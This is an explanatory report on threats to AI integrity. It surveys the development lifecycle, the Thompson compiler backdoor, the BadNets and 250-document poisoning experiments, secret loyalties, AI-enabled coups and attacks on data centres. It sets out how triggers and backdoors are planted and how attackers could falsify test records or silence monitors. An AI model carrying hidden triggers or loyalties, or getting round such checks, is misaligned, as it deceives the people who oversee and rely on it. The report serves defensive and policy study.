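# Tampering, insider sabotage and external damage as threats to AI systems in high-stakes use

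## The three threats and the parts of an AI system they reach

Tampering, insider sabotage and external damage are three ways that people or outside events, rather than honest design mistakes, can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. They matter most where people act on the system's output, such as in defence and intelligence, hospitals, and the control of power and water. Government use of AI has grown quickly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites figures in which the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. It also cites an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

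Planted behaviour is behaviour that a programmer, supplier or hacker has deliberately hidden in the system. Insider sabotage is deliberate harm by anyone with legitimate access to the system or its development, from a contractor to a chief executive. An insider may plant behaviour, delete records, switch off a monitor or spoil a training run. External damage affects the machinery, and its causes include a fault that flips a bit in memory, a flood, a power cut or a missile. The categories overlap. An engineer who hides a behaviour in a model for a foreign intelligence service has both planted behaviour and committed insider sabotage. The distinction matters mainly for defence, because checks on incoming data do little to stop an insider who runs them.

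### From training data to updates

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers train a network by feeding examples through it, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The report divides the development of a system into six stages, from data collection to updates after release, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

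*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages. A new stage begins wherever there is a change in who has access, what they can reach, or how they can reach it. The people with access fall into four classes: outsiders, insiders, end users, and the intermediaries who handle models and software between developer and customer. The scheme synthesizes earlier literature and doesn't measure where attacks happen, but it is a useful guide to who can reach what at each stage.

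Data collection is the stage most open to outsiders. Developers gather text and images from across the internet, then clean and filter them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that much of this work relies on outside sources, third-party tools and human annotators; a compromised software library could cut texts short or add noise to images. Large datasets are sometimes spread across many web domains. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), those domains can expire and go to auction, so a buyer can put altered material where developers will download it, without breaking into any system. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. One defence is a provenance record, which lists where each item came from and every later change to it, though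 Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can falsify that record.

Pre-training is the first and largest round of training. Over weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer's engineers control the run, but if the developer rents the chips, the computing company's staff can also reach it.

Post-training then shapes this base model's behaviour with smaller, selected datasets, such as examples of good answers or people's rankings of answers. Most of this data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs inside access to corrupt it. However, they note that if a company trains on its users' ratings, hostile users could shift the model's behaviour by rewarding the wrong answers. They also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly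 than data from the open web, because companies expect attacks to come from outside. They give no measurements to support this.

Training produces a set of files, and anyone who can overwrite them can substitute a model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums to guard against such a swap. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. A match proves only that the file is the one somebody signed, so the check won't detect a behaviour that was already in the model before signing. Batzolis and colleagues note that many models are distributed without even this check because there is no widely adopted standard.

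A developer delivers a model either by keeping the weights and letting customers send queries over the internet, or by making the model open-weight, which means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Hugging Face, the dominant hub for sharing models, holds more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The paper also cites research that found dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, so a customer may not know which older model a new one descends from. A system's supply chain is all the data, code, models, hardware and services it takes from others.

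Once in use, the model is one part of a larger system that includes filters on inputs and outputs, a store of documents, and software tools. The system runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and a network, so fire, flood or attack can stop it, just as they can stop a training run. Administrators can change its settings, and users can feed it misleading text. According to Batzolis and colleagues, an attacker who took over the automated pipeline that releases new versions could use that single break-in to insert a poisoned model, falsify its test records, turn off the filters and silence the alarms.

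Updates reopen all of these routes into the system. They often reach a working system automatically, without review, over a channel the customer already trusts, so Batzolis and colleagues treat them as a separate stage. The organisation that runs the system is responsible for how it uses the system but typically cannot see the developer's earlier choices.

### Integrity, availability and two aims of tampering

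Information security specialists classify harms by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to secrets, including the model's weights, have them. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authority, and availability means that it works when needed. Planted behaviour violates integrity, and a strike on a data centre reduces availability. A flipped bit can damage integrity by corrupting an answer, or availability by crashing the machine.

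Banerjee and Aarne define integrity a little more widely, as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" matters because a chief executive can authorise a change and may be able to override the security controls. A definition that excluded only unauthorised changes would miss those that a model's owner secretly made for private ends. They also argue that integrity gets too little attention, and that market incentives already protect availability because companies lose revenue and customers in an outage. This is persuasive for ordinary outages, but less so for rare disasters or for a ministry that runs its own servers and has no customers to lose.

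An attacker may tamper with a model to sabotage it or to subvert it. Model sabotage makes the model less capable or less reliable, and Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch most of it. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker's ends. Its crudest form is a steady political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor (some researchers call it a trojan) is harder to find because the behaviour appears only in response to a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a phrase, a random string of letters or a circumstance. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage. This example shows that sabotage and subversion can overlap, because the malfunction serves the attacker. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance one party's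 interests across many situations, and it needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models they knew could not yet scheme for somebody in this way, but that later ones might soon be able to.

### Weights, source code and Thompson's compiler

In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the instructions a programmer wrote and has a chance of finding a line that accepts a secret password. A model's behaviour arises from all its weights together, so there is no such line to find. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned data leave no obvious traces in the weights of the kind that security tools flag in altered code.

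Even readable code can mislead the people who read it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that hides its own backdoor. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers have source code too, and an earlier version of the compiler commonly translates it. Thompson, a Bell Labs programmer and a creator of the Unix operating system, gave the text as his Turing Award lecture in October 1983 and explained the trick in steps.

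He began with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code along with it. He then showed that a compiler can hold information that its source no longer contains. To make the compiler recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, programmers must first write the tab's numerical code, 11, in the source. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number is then only in the machine code, and each compiler copies it into the next.

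The attack combines the two. Thompson altered the compiler so that it added a password of his own whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice that, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete the added lines from the source, and the corrupt compiler would still insert both alterations into any compiler built from the clean source. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

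Thompson actually built the compiler backdoor, and *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reproduces the attack from his own files, which date from June 1975 or earlier and contain 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. According to that account, one other group at Bell Labs took the corrupt compiler and noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself. The growth came from a bug, so the backdoor was exposed by Thompson's mistake rather than by anyone reading the source.

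*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a remedy that Wheeler published in 2005 and extended, with a formal proof, in 2009. In the simplest case, a defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the source accurately represents that compiler. To evade this check, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler notes that a matching compiler may still be malicious, but a person can find out by reading its source.

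The remedy is hard to apply to weights. It requires repeating the build, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the resources to develop a leading model from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also requires that the reviewer end up with something readable. If somebody repeated a training run and got identical weights, that would show that the weights came from the stated data and code, but the reviewer would still have trillions of fragments of text and no way to tell from them what the model had learned.

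### Yampolskiy's pathways

Thompson dealt with a single deliberate attack. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) covers more generally how AI systems become dangerous, using a grid of causes and timing. Three causes are external to the system: deliberate human action, human error and the environment. The fourth, labelled "independently", covers changes that a self-improving system makes to itself. Each cause can operate before or after deployment, and Yampolskiy concedes that in practice a fault may enter at both times.

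Yampolskiy writes that anyone with the necessary access, "a programmer, tester, even janitor", may sabotage a system before deployment. Hackers may also break into an unfinished project, and somebody may deliberately train the system on unsafe data. After deployment, a hacker who reversed one sign in the formula that scores the system's success could turn a search for a cancer cure into an effort to maximise cancer cases. The environmental cause he gives after deployment is a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect. A system's friendliness might depend on that one bit, though he calls such an accident highly unlikely. His environmental causes before deployment are stranger, and include an AI system decoded from an extraterrestrial signal.

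He considers deliberate malice the most dangerous cause and the hardest to defend against, because someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every other kind of fault in it. He adds that sceptics who dismiss AI dangers as accidental side effects have no answer to a danger that somebody designed. Both points are about how bad the worst case could be, and the paper has no figures on how often any of its pathways occurs.

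*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, based its own classification by cause on Yampolskiy's grid, on the ground that it was simple, comprehensive and highly cited. But the grid fits the three threats imperfectly. It puts insiders and intruders in the same cell, although different defences stop them. It also has no cell for a system that merely stops working, because Yampolskiy asks how a system becomes dangerous. A flood in a data centre doesn't make an AI system malevolent, but it can still harm a hospital that relies on that system.

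### An invented example: ranking threat reports

Suppose that a defence ministry receives thousands of threat reports a day and uses an AI assistant to rank them, so that analysts read the most urgent first. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, which the ministry keeps on its own servers. A contractor fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, on old reports that analysts had ranked. A supplier sends updates every few months. When analysts correct a bad ranking, the contractor uses the correction in the next round of training. The threats could enter at each of these points:

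| Part of the system | Who or what can reach it | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Web data behind the open-weight model | Anyone who publishes on the sites that its developer collects | Planted behaviour: the model learns to treat a certain phrase as the mark of a harmless report |
| Training at the original developer | Staff, and intruders with stolen logins | Planted behaviour, which is also insider sabotage if an employee is responsible |
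| Download and storage of the weights | The hub, and the ministry's administrators | Planted behaviour: somebody swaps the file for another model |
| The contractor's fine-tuning | The contractor's staff, and the analysts who ranked the old reports | Insider sabotage: false rankings teach the model to push one region's reports down the list |
| Incoming reports | Anyone who can get a message into the ministry's channels | A trigger switches on behaviour that somebody planted earlier |
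| Servers and settings | Administrators | Insider sabotage: an administrator deletes logs or excludes a source |
| Building, power supply and chips | Fire, flood, memory faults, enemy action | External damage: no ranking, or a corrupt one |
| Updates | The supplier's staff, and intruders in its release pipeline | Planted behaviour arrives after the ministry has finished its tests |
| Analysts' corrections | Analysts | Insider sabotage: false corrections shift the rankings little by little |

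Now an urgent report appears at the bottom of the list. From the screen alone, the analyst could not tell whether the cause was a trigger, a false training example, a memory fault or an ordinary error by a model that ranks imperfectly even without interference. The ministry can question its own staff and inspect its own servers, but for everything that happened earlier it depends on what the developer, the contractor and the supplier are able and willing to tell it.

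## Four views of where the danger lies

The ministry in that example has a limited budget, and specialists disagree about how to spend it. Some would rely on ordinary security, such as strict control of logins, networks and software. Others would inspect the model itself for hidden behaviour. A third group worries most about the people who lawfully control the model, and a fourth would give equal weight to the building and its power supply. Few deny the other dangers, but they differ over which is most likely, which would do the most harm, and which somebody is already dealing with.

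### Ordinary security will contain tampering

People who trust ordinary security start from how much effort an attack takes. To make a model misbehave on cue, an attacker needs some skill in machine learning, a way to influence the training, and patience. Banerjee and Aarne, who take the threat seriously, describe poisoning public data as a gamble, because the attacker can't control whether the material survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Stealing a password is quicker, and the thief soon knows whether it worked. An attacker who wants to steal money or secrets or disable a network will therefore usually not tamper with the weights. The defences against stolen passwords also protect the weights, because someone who can't get into the training system can't alter what is in it.

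Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, bases his view on what he sees in his work. In the Help Net Security interview *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, he says that most incidents still hit programmers' everyday tools and the public repositories from which they download code. Manipulated weights, he says, appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. He describes a live campaign, called Phantom Raven, that exploits AI coding assistants without altering any model. The assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and the attackers register those invented names and upload malware under them. A developer or an automated script that follows the recommendation then installs the malware.

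Lee would spend first on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a compromised machine cannot reach the rest. Its great advantage is that the defender doesn't have to guess what will go wrong, because the barrier holds whether the trouble began with a stolen login, a bad package or a planted behaviour. But a barrier only limits where a compromised system can reach, and some systems can do harm through the output they are supposed to produce. The ministry's assistant, for example, could do damage by putting an urgent report at the bottom of the list, without crossing any boundary in the network.

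Lee sells security, so he has an interest in the answer, and he gives no counts of incidents. He also doesn't expect the pattern to last. He warns that tampering with weights, now known from demonstrations, could become headline news if a single campaign were discovered outside the laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect security measures to be enough, and cite Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025). But Miyazono calls for a large new government programme because he thinks nobody yet knows how to stop tampering, so his paper better supports the opposite view.

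Nevo comes closer in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He proposes a national effort to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage through work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. The goal is Security Level 5, the highest grade in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report he co-wrote from the research organisation RAND. The report grades AI companies' defences by the strength of the attacker they could withstand.

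Banerjee and Aarne want to extend the same scale to tampering. By their account, defences at level 3 should stop about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. At level 4 the attackers number about a hundred, working for a year with up to $10 million, and at level 5 a state may commit a thousand people for several years and close to $1 billion. Nevo's case therefore rests on security that he thinks companies could build, without claiming they already have it. Even with that security, he promises protection from the overwhelming majority of attackers but only the option of resisting the most capable states.

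The argument from cost is still strong, and Banerjee and Aarne accept much of it. They leave criminal gangs off their list of likely culprits because ransomware and theft pay better than tampering with a model. They also expect states to be selective. Even a rich intelligence service has a limited stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) and may not want to use one up on a minor target. The strength of this reasoning depends on whether AI models remain minor targets.

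### The model needs defences of its own

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expect models to become major targets. They open with an invented scenario set in late 2028. In it, Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions of dollars planting flaws in thousands of pieces of American software. Each flaw takes its own effort to plant, and defenders keep repairing them. But by 2028 a handful of AI coding agents write about 95% of the new code at the top American technology companies, so an attacker who corrupts one agent can reach software across the economy.

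In the scenario, the spies steal the logins of several engineers at an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The finished agent adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software, but so rarely that they look like ordinary mistakes. The company discovers this nine months later. Nobody can tell which code written in the meantime is safe, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

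This is fiction, and the spies begin by stealing logins, which good ordinary security might have prevented. But it does answer the argument from cost, because tampering with a model, though expensive as a way to break into one company, could be cheap per company if it let the attacker into thousands. The same would be true on a smaller scale if many ministries used one supplier's model to rank their reports.

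Banerjee and Aarne base their complaint that integrity is neglected mainly on a comparison with confidentiality. RAND's work gives companies a list of threats to the secrecy of their weights and a scale of defences. Banerjee and Aarne argue that no comparable framework exists for integrity, so a company that wanted to guard against tampering would have no agreed standard to meet. They accept that a company would suffer if the public learned that it had released a corrupted model. But that incentive is weaker than it looks, because a well-hidden backdoor might never be discovered, while the precautions are a daily burden. They include requiring several people to approve a change to the training data, and dividing the work on data filters so that no employee knows the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne say that many such measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting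 them.

The complaint needs some qualification, because the US government was paying for research on this exact problem before ChatGPT existed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it the next year. Reese, who managed the programme, explains with Kulp-McDowall and colleagues in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it concentrated on methods customers could apply to a model after training, because they can seldom check the data and methods behind a model they obtain from somebody else.

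Reese and colleagues also give an example that shows the risk of relying on ordinary security alone. Some organisations use AI to detect intruders on their networks, which makes the model part of their ordinary security. An attacker who poisoned the model's training data could teach it to ignore any traffic that carried a hidden trigger, and could then get past it at will.

The managers of TrojAI conclude that researchers can find some hidden behaviour but can't be certain of having removed it. They recommend several layers of protection, including careful sourcing of data, filters on a working system, and good conventional security. So they don't reject Lee's advice, but they think an organisation that followed only that advice would leave a gap.

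Miyazono is more alarmed, calling models with hidden triggers "sleeper agents" and saying that there are "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating the attack". Taken literally, this is too strong, since TrojAI developed detection methods that worked on some models. But Reese and colleagues share his concern about large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, and call their security an unsolved problem. Miyazono imagines a military assistant that becomes unreliable, or strangely reluctant to recommend force, whenever somebody mentions a particular city. A single mention could then distort every later answer about the battlefield.

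He doubts that anyone now working on the problem can solve it alone. AI companies are racing one another and have resisted stricter security, often because the necessary tools don't exist. Charities that do research on AI safety are too small. He thinks TrojAI had the right target but too little money and too little contact with the companies that build the leading models. He proposes a new federal office with $250 million for a pilot in which some teams would try to poison models or break into companies and others would try to stop them.

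He cites Eligible Receiver 97, a secret 1997 exercise, as a precedent, and so do Banerjee and Aarne. A team from the US National Security Agency, using only publicly available tools, simulated attacks on military networks and essential civilian services. The team found the defences inadequate, and the results led to the creation of the body that eventually became US Cyber Command. The precedent supports testing systems before an enemy attacks them, but it doesn't show whether tests of AI models would reveal as many weaknesses as the exercise found in the networks of 1997.

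### The gravest threat is whoever controls the model

People who design security systems and inspections usually assume that a model's owner wants it to be clean. Two groups of critics question that assumption, but they have different owners in mind and would make different changes.

#### Leaders who could turn a model to private ends

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who has tried this in the past has needed many helpers, including soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper describes three dangers: a leader might openly build AI systems that obey only one person, secretly build loyalties into systems that others trust, or keep the most powerful capabilities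 for a few insiders. Such leaders include company executives as well as heads of state and military commanders.

Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can do more than override security controls. A chief executive can explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviewers. One who secretly controlled a very capable model could run campaigns to sway public debate and policy. The model might also help preserve that control, because companies increasingly train new models on text written by older ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this training could pass a model's loyalty to the next generation.

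Davidson and his co-authors cite Enron, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and Theranos, the blood-testing company that deceived its investors and patients, as evidence that concentrated power invites abuse. These cases show that executives can carry on a large deception for years. They are weaker evidence that one could be kept up indefinitely, because the truth came out in each case, and at Theranos employees helped to expose it. Davidson and his co-authors would reply that we could lose this protection when AI systems replace the employees.

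For now, the fear of executives depends on two conditions that may not be met together. The model must be capable of a secret loyalty, which Banerjee and Aarne thought was still to come, and the executive needs someone to do the work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the training process and attract less notice than their bosses. That makes them a danger themselves, but it also means a chief executive with a secret plan would probably have to tell some of them about it.

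#### Suppliers who could change or withdraw a model

The US Department of Defense is worried instead about the supplier's control over a model, and this worry underlies its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A supplier may be able to alter a model, restrict its use or withdraw it while the armed forces are relying on it. It could do this through the access it needs to maintain the product, without breaking into anything.

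This concern applies even when the supplier acts in good faith. If a company decides that a military operation violates its terms and its model stops helping, an officer in the middle of that operation faces the same loss as if an enemy had disabled the system. A government can also argue that decisions about military operations belong to people who answer to voters and courts, and that a private company shouldn't be able to reverse them through a software setting.

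This differs from the fear of a coup. A would-be dictator has to hide what the model is doing, whereas a supplier can publish its restrictions in advance and write them into the contract. The victim is also a paying customer rather than the public. Most importantly, the remedies can conflict. A ministry that fears its supplier will want sole control of the model. But Davidson and his co-authors fear heads of state and commanders as well as executives, and for them a supplier that can refuse may be a useful check.

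Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have their staff use one company's model to check another's. This would make an agency harder to deceive through one corrupted model and give it an alternative if a supplier withdrew, although changing models in a hurry could itself cause errors.

### Loss of service and physical attack deserve equal weight

So far the main danger has been a model that works for the wrong person, but one that doesn't work at all can be just as harmful. Some strategists expect governments to cause such failures on purpose.

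The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it first and kept control of it might be able to dominate all the others. If that state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think stopping it would be relatively easy.

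*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It could begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to physical strikes. Because every leading state could do this to the others, none could safely rush to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

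Critics have concentrated on the claim that these threats would keep the peace. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side holds back because the other could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike before anybody has attacked it, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. If that rival has nuclear weapons, a raid on a data centre could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

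Delaney and Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, emphasise that a government may not know how far a foreign laboratory has got and cannot be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the project. No event as unmistakable as a missile launch marks the point at which the government should act. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, is more sympathetic to the idea but thinks that states would have to act on earlier warning signs, because waiting until AI systems were rapidly improving themselves might leave too little time to respond.

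These are serious objections to MAIM as a way of preventing war, but they are much weaker evidence that data centres are safe. A government might order an attack even if it was likely to fail or make matters worse, and an attempt is more likely if deterrence is as unstable as the critics believe. The weaker claim, that states will regard one another's AI projects as targets, could be true even if the rest of the theory is wrong. It depends on governments believing that AI will decide who holds power, which they may believe whether or not it is true.

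The IAPS position that market incentives already protect availability seems to point the other way, but companies spend to prevent their own losses. If a model fails for an hour, the provider may lose an hour's fees, while a hospital that depended on it may lose much more. The provider also doesn't have much commercial reason to prepare for a campaign by a foreign state. The incentive is even weaker for training, because no customer loses service on the day somebody spoils a training run.

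The two positions differ largely on timing, and on whether defences that companies built for ordinary outages would be of much use against a state. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks on training infrastructure from their study, but they consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China. They think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, because AI isn't yet essential to developing weapons. They note that such attacks have in the past targeted military projects and essential infrastructure, and give as examples Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. They expect AI to become a target too as it becomes more important to weapons.

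### Questions that divide the views

The value of ordinary security depends on how much access an attacker needs. If planting a behaviour requires control of a company's training systems, strict logins and segmented networks protect the model along with everything else. If a few web pages are enough, the attacker bypasses those defences, and the case for ordinary security is much weaker.

It also matters whether anyone can find planted behaviour afterwards. If inspection could reliably find it, the ministry could accept a model from a source it didn't trust. Otherwise, the ministry must either trust the source or restrict what the model is allowed to do. It would then depend more on supply-chain controls, such as signatures and provenance records, and would need to know whether these keep bad components out or only record where they came from.

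People run those controls. A company can require two engineers to approve a change, but that helps little if both report to the person who wants it. How seriously to take the fear of executives therefore depends on how far anyone can check insiders, especially senior ones.

The dispute over suppliers is partly about intent. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that states its limits openly gives the customer a chance to plan around them or buy elsewhere. A commander who needs a system to work may still see no difference between a saboteur and a supplier that refuses on principle.

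Finally, availability may not be a solved problem. Records of past outages can show how well companies cope with faults and storms, but are a poor guide to what would happen if a state attacked several data centres at once.

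## How hidden behaviour is planted in a model and how much access it takes

An attacker plants a backdoor through a model's ordinary training, using examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. The training algorithm treats these examples like any others, so the model learns the pairing along with everything else. The danger depends on how many such examples the attacker needs and who can supply them.

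### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this kind of attack on neural networks. It describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier or downloads one that is already trained. The customer holds back some labelled images, tests the network on them and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer therefore wants a network that classifies ordinary images well and misclassifies images only when the trigger appears.

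Ordinary training can produce such a network. The algorithm searches for the weights with the lowest total loss, where the loss on one example measures how far the network's answer is from the label. Once the trainer has added poisoned examples, the total has two parts:

Total loss = Σ L(F(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(F(x′), y′) over the poisoned examples

Here F is the network, x is a clean image and y is its true label. The image x′ contains the trigger, and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants. L is the loss on a single example. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label in the training data. This loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows quickly as p falls.

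Suppose the training set has 1,000 clean photographs of road signs, 300 of which show stop signs. The attacker adds 50 photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labels them "speed limit". We can compare three possible networks. Each gives a label a probability of 95% when it agrees with the label, for a loss of 0.051, and only 2% when it disagrees, for a loss of 3.91.

| Network | Loss on 1,000 clean images | Loss on 50 stickered images | Total |
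|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sticker | 51.3 | 195.6 | 246.9 |
| Calls every stop sign a speed-limit sign | 1,209.5 | 2.6 | 1,212.1 |
| Calls only stickered stop signs speed-limit signs | 51.3 | 2.6 | 53.9 |

Training favours the third network because only that one does well on both parts. The stickered images make up less than 5% of the training set but account for almost 80% of the first network's loss, so fitting them greatly reduces the total. The first and third networks get exactly the same score on the customer's test images, which have no stickers.

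In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and his co-authors used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

The researchers then trained a detector on 8,612 photographs of American road signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored versions classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

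The backdoor wasn't perfectly hidden. With one of the three stickers, a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer would probably have missed this drop by looking only at average accuracy, but might have become suspicious after checking each kind of sign separately.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a customer might do to adapt a downloaded model. The new network was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images with the sticker. The ministry's contractor could inherit a weakness from an open-weight model in the same way, even if the contractor's own data had not been tampered with.

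### The 250-document experiment

In *BadNets*, the attacker ran the training. The smallest share of poisoned training data reported to work in its digit-recognition experiment was 10%. Nobody outside an AI company controls a tenth of the text that a language model is trained on, so this result alone was weak evidence about poisoning through the open web. Later studies of pre-training used much smaller shares, but still assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

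Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the standard runs, each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. The largest models therefore each read about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

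The researchers tried to make models write normally until they met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document therefore began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

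Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack still worked about equally well on both. If its success had depended on the percentage of poisoned data, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, the share in an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, would have taken about 155,000 documents. One person could write 250 documents, but 155,000 would take an organisation or a good deal of automation.

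If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, doubling the training data leaves the attacker's work about the same and gives the developer twice as much text to search. Under the old assumption, doubling the data would also have doubled the attacker's work.

The combined loss makes this less surprising. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the model unlearn what it learned from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater dilution. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive weight updates that include some poisoned data, but they leave this for others to investigate.

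They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, in which the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning. There they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For this experiment they fitted a formula:

Success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

In this formula, n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. With 1,000 training examples, 30 poisoned ones give a success rate of about 80%. With 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same result. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding that the number of poisoned examples needed barely rises as the training set grows.

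### What the experiment left open

Producing gibberish on command would be a nuisance in a chatbot and a real problem in a hospital system, but this behaviour is far simpler than leaking files or hiding one kind of threat report. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They don't know whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents. They also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could get 250 documents past a company's filters.

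The largest gap is that the main experiments measured models straight after the poisoned training, whereas a company would then post-train its model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. In a small test, Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German when given the trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples cut the rate to below 30%.

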